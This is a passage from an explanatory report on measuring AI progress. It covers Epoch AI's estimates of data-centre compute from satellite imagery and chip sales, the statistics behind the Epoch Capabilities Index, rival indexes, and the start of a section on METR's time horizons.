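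The most detailed record of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (34 points), the model itself (30) and its use after release (36). Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

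Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies often reveal new information in these reports, which raises their scores, so some of the fall in the average reflects less cooperation with the Index itself.

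The results for compute are easier to interpret. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine compute indicators. Some companies had become more secretive. AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta, whose openness about Llama 3.1 made the calculations above possible, didn't disclose the compute for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues also note that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the least open developers' models used the most compute. Estimates are therefore likely to be least accurate for the models that matter most to the frontier trend.

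### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and training time, but they have to show this only to regulators who ask for it. They must publish a summary of their training data. They must also notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which offers companies one way to comply, encourages them to consider publishing more of their documentation. Wan and colleagues found no sign by December 2025 that the code had made companies more open overall. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, was one of the code's 13 authors.

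California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As enacted in 2025, it requires them to publish a report with each new model, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to publish training compute, even though that determines whether the law applies. Outsiders often can't work it out. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 31-fold error in either direction could put the true figure below the European threshold or well above the Californian one.

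Stock-market rules have been more useful to Epoch AI than either law. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu call these filings their best source so far. They hope for more if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. But the filings give only costs, and converting a cost into FLOP again requires assumptions about utilisation and the price per chip-hour, which Denain and Wu put at $1.50 to $3.

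## Counting AI chips and data centres from public evidence

A data centre is harder to hide than a training run because it needs land, permits, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI uses such evidence to estimate the computing capacity of each large site it tracks. It separately estimates how many AI chips companies have sold worldwide. Comparing the two estimates shows roughly how much of the world's AI computing capacity is at the tracked sites.

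### Finding the sites

Most leads on data centres come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft buildings in an Ohio business park while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre there.

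From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for three features together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows beside it. There is also normally a substation. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a building. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting fans takes much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which Epoch AI has to buy.

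Permits provide details that images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need a permit that lists the number of generators they will install and the power of each. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity indicates the site's peak demand. Full backup is becoming less common at the largest sites, so Epoch AI checks the total against other evidence.

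The database concentrates on the largest sites, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It includes a planned site only once construction has begun, so its coverage of the future mostly extends only two or three years. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner.

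### From cooling units to computing capacity

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team wants to know the power first, because they can then work out the computing capacity and cost.

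Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It then estimates IT power, the electrical power that a data centre can supply to its computers:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

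The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. The power of the whole facility is IT power multiplied by another ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI normally sets peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power.

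The next two formulas convert IT power into chips and chips into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and IT overheads}}$$

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{peak 8-bit speed per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

The number in the last formula is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's data sheet lists twice that speed, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers, and Epoch AI doesn't think most large training runs use this shortcut.

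Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a building contains, so it infers them from its data on chip owners. It assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chip, the TPU v6e and TPU v7.

For example, one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling overhead at a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2, so the calculation below uses 1.1. It assumes that every chip is a TPU v6e, which Epoch AI lists at 380 watts and about 0.93 H100-equivalents. The other overheads for Google's servers multiply to 1.74.

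| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 7 towers × 30.1 MW | 210.5 MW |
| IT power | 210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 | 191 MW |
| Number of chips | 191 MW ÷ (380 W × 1.74) | 289,000 |
| Computing capacity | 289,000 × 0.93 | 269,000 H100-equivalents |
| Capital cost | 0.191 GW × $38 billion | $7.3 billion |

Changing the cooling overhead to 1 or 1.2 would change the computing capacity only to 296,000 or 247,000. The type of chip matters more. If the building contained H100s, which draw 700 watts each, the same power and overheads would support only about 157,000.

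The choice of chip also explains why the world's largest site by power can differ from the largest by computing capacity. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first by IT power, with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts but more computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000. Amazon's Trainium2 chip draws 500 watts and has about 0.67 times the computing capacity of an H100. By the formulas above, filling New Carlisle with these chips would give about 800,000 H100-equivalents, close to the published figure.

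Epoch AI estimates cost more simply, by multiplying each site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. Of that, $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. When the database opened, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The two rates are nearly the same, because IT power is 1.14 times server power in Epoch AI's model, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that construction has become cheaper. Because the same rate applies to every site, the published costs are power estimates converted to dollars, and any error in the power carries over to them.

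### Omaha, Abilene and Fairwater

Epoch AI could check its result for the Omaha building against a permit, which states that the cooling towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove 211.7 megawatts. The model's estimate was less than 1% too low. Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in only one other case, and its estimate there was also nearly exact. But the permit confirms only the first line of the table above and contains no information about the chips.

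No single document established the facility power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI had six estimates per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy. The highest estimate is 37% above the lowest, a fairly small difference for such different methods. The choice still required judgement, since averaging the highest and lowest estimates would have given 165 megawatts.

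The method failed at first on Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook the site's air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers like those in Omaha. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for their size. The researchers could tell something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building that size. They might have missed the mistake if the estimate had been plausible, especially without a second source.

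Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another estimate to compare with, such as one from the number of chips, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. This range may overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the model could be wrong by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. It also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

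With an error of a factor of 1.4, the estimates can't show which site is the biggest, since New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by only 10% in IT power. The error matters less for the trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened the first Colossus in 2024. At that pace, an error of 1.4 would misdate a milestone by about three and a half months.

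### Counting chips from sales

The other count, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is most reliable for NVIDIA, the largest seller. NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split this revenue between chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

In late 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips from about $126 billion of revenue. That revenue would mean 5 million chips at Huang's average price, so Epoch AI assumes somewhat higher prices. For Blackwell, the next generation, it estimates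 2.54 million chips, while NVIDIA reported 3 million. The Hopper overcount offsets most of the Blackwell undercount, so the total number of chips is only about 2% too low. The shortfall in computing capacity is probably larger, because Blackwell chips are faster.

Other companies publish less information. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it uses, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that supplies them, and divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch relies on outside analysts for Huawei and has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate.

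The count is meant to include chips that customers have received but may not have installed, and it does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. The world's working capacity is therefore somewhat smaller than the count.

### Two growth rates for one stock of chips

Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* uses this count to report that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The total sold so far has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and the AI Index also charts this growth. The two rates are compatible because the seven-month rate covers a longer period, which includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of the total will gradually approach it.

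Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is still slowing, but the change is not statistically significant. The data may show only a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Google's chip supply has meanwhile grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing capacity rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share were newer, faster chips.

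H100-equivalents compare chips only by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This suits training better than inference, where a chip often spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. A chip with faster memory or better links to other chips can therefore serve more users without doing arithmetic any faster. Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for memory and communication between chips.

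The difference is large for AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the new index with the chip-sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips were thus about 1.8 times better for running agents than expected from their arithmetic speed alone. A forecaster who counts H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate growth in the number of agents that could work at the same time.

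### What share of the world's chips the sites contain

The database's coverage is the computing capacity of its listed data centres divided by that of all chips sold. At its launch in November 2025, the database listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and 27% of the world's capacity (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). On 3 December, Epoch AI put coverage at 46%.

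The four largest sites by IT power average about 1,080 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the other sites matched them, the database's 15.1 gigawatts would contain about 16 million H100-equivalents, and coverage of 46% would put the world total at roughly 35 million. This is reasonably close to the 39 million that 2.6-fold growth from 15 million would give. Liang's figure of 12 million for the July sites doesn't fit these estimates, because at 27% coverage it would imply 44 million worldwide. It probably includes buildings that were still under construction.

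The 90% interval for coverage runs from 30% to 79%, so the database could be missing as little as 21% of the world's AI computing capacity or as much as 70%. The interval is wide partly because each count is uncertain. The two counts share some evidence, since Epoch AI uses large Amazon data centres to set a minimum for Amazon's chip sales. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than if they were fully independent.

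Coverage tripled in 13 months largely because the researchers added sites, so the database's total rose much faster than the world's computing capacity. Chip sales are a better measure of growth. Some of the missing capacity is probably in data centres below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and could add up to a lot. The list is also mostly American, which partly reflects where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. One of the largest Chinese sites, Huawei's in Horinger, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

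### Other observers of the same buildings

The research company SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to follow data centres, but it sells its model to businesses for forecasting, market intelligence and tracking construction. Outsiders can't look up its estimate for a site or check how often it has been wrong. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, sources and mistakes, including the one at Fairwater. But it uses prices and a typical PUE published by SemiAnalysis, so if the two agreed about a site, they might be relying on the same assumption.

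*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, examines two sites in detail rather than trying to count the world's chips. Its author, a trained image analyst, had earlier worked on Epoch AI's database. The first case is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appears to have been still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

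The second case is the original Colossus in Memphis. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI's permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The images gave a less precise estimate of power, with Epoch AI's calculations ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300.

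The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site or finding an unknown one. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had been more sceptical in late 2024, arguing that it was hard to learn the number of chips, their type or their power use from images. Epoch AI's results partly address their doubts about power use. Their doubt about chips remains reasonable, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from sales and ownership data.

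### Users, purposes and plans

Knowing who owns a data centre isn't enough to tell who uses it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta rent out much of their computing power through cloud services. Customers can use such machines from anywhere, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out, so a site's location reveals little about who benefits from it. The contracts are often secret and can change. In its list of record-holding sites, Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus, which xAI built for its own models.

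Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI, but it has no precise figure for how much each leading developer uses, which limits what forecasters can conclude about any one developer. If these developers can take a larger share of existing chips, their computing power can grow faster than the world total for some years. Once they hold most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production.

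Satellite images also cannot distinguish training from inference, because chips produce heat either way. Average power use is typically only 60–80% of capacity. A site's full set of chips isn't necessarily available for one training run, because the buildings that Epoch AI groups together may not share a network. Colossus 2 nominally has enough chips for a far larger run than Grok 4's, but that alone is not evidence that anyone has attempted one.

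Plans are the least reliable part of the record. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five data centres to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. A year later, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were clearly above that level, and Abilene was at or near it. Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch AI had expected to pass one gigawatt in May, was not among the five largest sites by IT power. Its computers therefore had at most 473 megawatts, and the whole facility at most about 660 megawatts, even with the higher PUE of 1.4. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026 and had 1.11 million in late November.

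Construction can also stop partway. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and ten months later Epoch AI still forecast that the whole site would be running by September 2027, with 5 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images can show whether work has resumed, but not whether Microsoft will still want the building, or have the chips to fill it, when it is finished.

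## Combining benchmarks into a capability index

Data on chips and data centres show how much computing power developers have, but not how capable their models are. Trackers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A single benchmark therefore can't show a long-term trend.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A later model can beat that score by at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better it is at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 99.9% on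 the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber security test.

Hard benchmarks do little to distinguish weak models from one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. Their paper, which Google DeepMind funded, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

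### Linking easy tests to hard ones

The index connects benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks show how this works:

| Model | GSM8K (school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
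| o3-mini (high effort) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% |

No model in this dataset has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but the two can be compared through a third benchmark of competition problems. GPT-4 answered most of the GSM8K questions and almost none of the competition problems, so the competition problems must be much harder. GPT-5 answered most of the competition problems but only a quarter of FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. The ECI makes such comparisons across 41 benchmarks at once.

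It does so with item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b \times (C_m - D_b)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.

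Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of about 162.5, which is 17.1 points above the difficulty of both, so the formula gives

$$\sigma(0.08 \times 17.1) \approx 0.80 \qquad \sigma(0.21 \times 17.1) \approx 0.97$$

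| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 162.5 | 80% | 97% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply when their ECI scores are close to 145, but it saturates sooner than WeirdML. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

### Fitting the index

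Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the benchmark scores alone. It doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

Until late 2026, Epoch AI used the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. It then switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed scores likely. This gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. The published ECI is the average of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

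Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve. Epoch AI lets the typical error differ between benchmarks and makes it shrink as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If the typical error on a benchmark is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, it should be 6 points when the expected score is 90%.

To receive an ECI score, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on the same scale. Once it qualifies, all its other benchmark scores count as well. The rule excludes models that Epoch AI has too little evidence to place. It could also exclude a very strong model that scored above 90% on nearly everything, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

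The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no error bars as a result, and the intervals for every other model describe its position relative to these two. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

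The Bayesian method can't handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. By the index's formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would put it 44 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the problem is likely to grow as frontier models get more perfect scores.

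The benchmarks also vary in quality. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to decide on the other four. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results or train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI reduces selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but these don't remove the problem of models trained for particular tests.

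### The frontier trend

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits another through the 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

| Reasoning model | Release | ECI | Trend line at release |
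|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The last two models came out after the period Epoch AI used to fit the line, so their scores are a test of the trend. Both were above it. Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above, about five months ahead of the trend. Its score is at the top of the 90% range the trend implied for the next record, roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that this is only one data point. The record has already passed the 169 that Cotra forecast for the end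 of 2026.

Scores can change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166, three points lower than in November. At 14 points a year, that revision equals two and a half months of progress. The Bayesian method probably explains only part of the revision, since it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Anyone checking an ECI forecast therefore needs to know which version of the index the forecaster used.

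### Do equal gaps mean equal gains?

Saying that progress has sped up from 6 to 14 points a year assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Critics argue that the ECI can show which model is more capable but not by how much. Their argument has four steps:

1. Comparing rates of progress requires a scale with equal intervals, like a thermometer, on which each degree stands for the same increase in temperature.
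2. Benchmark scores don't provide one. A model that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%, but the percentages don't reveal how large the difference in ability is.
3. The ECI gets its intervals from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and slope. A different curve could fit the scores about as well, rank the models in the same order and space them differently.
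4. Even with the right curve, the ECI would measure how well models do on benchmarks. Capability in general could rise faster or slower than that.

The number of points a gain is worth depends on which S-curve relates capability to benchmark scores, and the definition of capability gives no reason to prefer either of the two compared here. On Epoch AI's curve, going from 50% to 73% takes as many points as going from 99.3% to 99.75%. On a similar curve based on the normal distribution, the second gain takes only a little over half as many points as the first.

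The choice of benchmarks adds to the doubt about the speed-up in 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the areas where these models are strongest. The benchmarks released since then also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If the curve doesn't describe old and new benchmarks equally well, some of the apparent speed-up could come from the change in benchmarks.

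Epoch AI maintains that its scale is linear in theory, so that going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion to the ECI. On any one benchmark, a given gain in points multiplies a model's odds (the ratio of its expected score to the remainder) by the same factor wherever the model starts. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. This follows from the assumed S-curve, so it supports Epoch AI's claim of linearity only if the curve is right. Ho and colleagues found that their statistical model explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 40 results, which is a good fit but doesn't rule out other curves.

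A better reply compares the index with a measure in different units. Ho and colleagues found a close linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Later models broadly fit this pattern. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points more than Claude Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was about 2.5 times as long. This agreement makes it less likely that the ECI's spacing is just a product of the curve. It doesn't prove that either scale has equal intervals, though, because nobody has shown that each doubling of task length requires the same gain in capability.

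Some of the evidence for the speed-up doesn't depend on the spacing between scores. GPT-4.5, the last and best non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's trend, scored 137.6. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order would show that reasoning models had moved ahead. But the claim that progress has since been more than twice as fast does depend on the spacing.

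Forecasters can predict next year's top score without settling whether each point on the index represents an equal gain. They need the trend to continue, and a straight line is convenient either way. The objection matters much more when they want to know what a model scoring 200 could do, such as whether it could replace a human researcher, because extending the line only predicts when a model would reach that score.

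### One number for uneven abilities

A single score also hides the differences between a model's abilities. Epoch AI partly addresses this with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. In Lee's comparison, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. Astra's mathematics score was 170, meaning it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 170. But it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a programmer choosing by general score would have picked the weaker model for programming.

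Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. This is weak evidence that the companies were training for different strengths.

The problem is greater when an index puts people and models on the same scale. No single ranking can fit the results of both, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

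In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a version of the index with four skills instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weight for each skill, and a model's expected score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were roughly level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts in abstract reasoning.

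The four-skill version predicted held-out scores better than a one-skill version, but it needed more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and many sets of skills fitted those scores equally well. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups shifted by months or years as a result. The ECI is less detailed but better supported by the available data.

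Neither version covers everything that makes a model useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Averages and votes

Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself and averages the scores, so it doesn't need to link benchmarks through overlapping results. An average is easier to understand than the ECI, but it gives a rise from 20% to 30% on one test the same weight as a rise from 85% to 95%. The average also stops rising when the tests saturate, so the company has to replace them.

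When an index replaces tests, its scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points in early September. By mid-November its score was 57, most likely because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points more, or 62. A chart that compared the older model's September score with the newer model's November score would show a gain of one point instead of five.

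The score also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest. That difference is much larger than the gaps between the leading models, so a ranking means little without the effort setting.

The two indexes can rank the same models differently. In September, Artificial Analysis put Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1, while the ECI had Astra ahead. In November, Bogaart and colleagues gave a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable of the two. That figure accounts for uncertainty within Epoch AI's statistical model, but not for the possibility that a different choice of benchmarks would reverse the order. In November, both indexes ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first.

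Arena's ranking by public votes looks very different but uses nearly the same mathematics as the ECI. If $C$ is the natural logarithm of a model's strength $s$ in the Bradley–Terry method, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(C_A - C_B)$$

This is the ECI formula with a slope of 1 and a rival model in place of the benchmark. A given difference in $C$ implies the same share of votes anywhere on the scale. The scale can't saturate as a benchmark does, because the rivals improve too, but it becomes less informative if voters can no longer tell good answers apart. The votes measure only differences between models, so if every model improved by the same amount, the results of new votes would stay the same. Arena can therefore show progress over time only by comparing new models with older ones, directly or through a chain of shared rivals.

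## How METR measures time horizons

The ECI has no natural unit, so a score of 160 means little to someone who doesn't know how other models scored. METR instead expresses capability in hours and minutes of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter human completion time for tasks that METR predicts it will complete 80% of the time.

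*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. In its summary of the paper, METR (2025) suggests this is because AI agents can often do each step but struggle to string many steps together. Tasks with many steps generally take people longer.

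### What the hours mean

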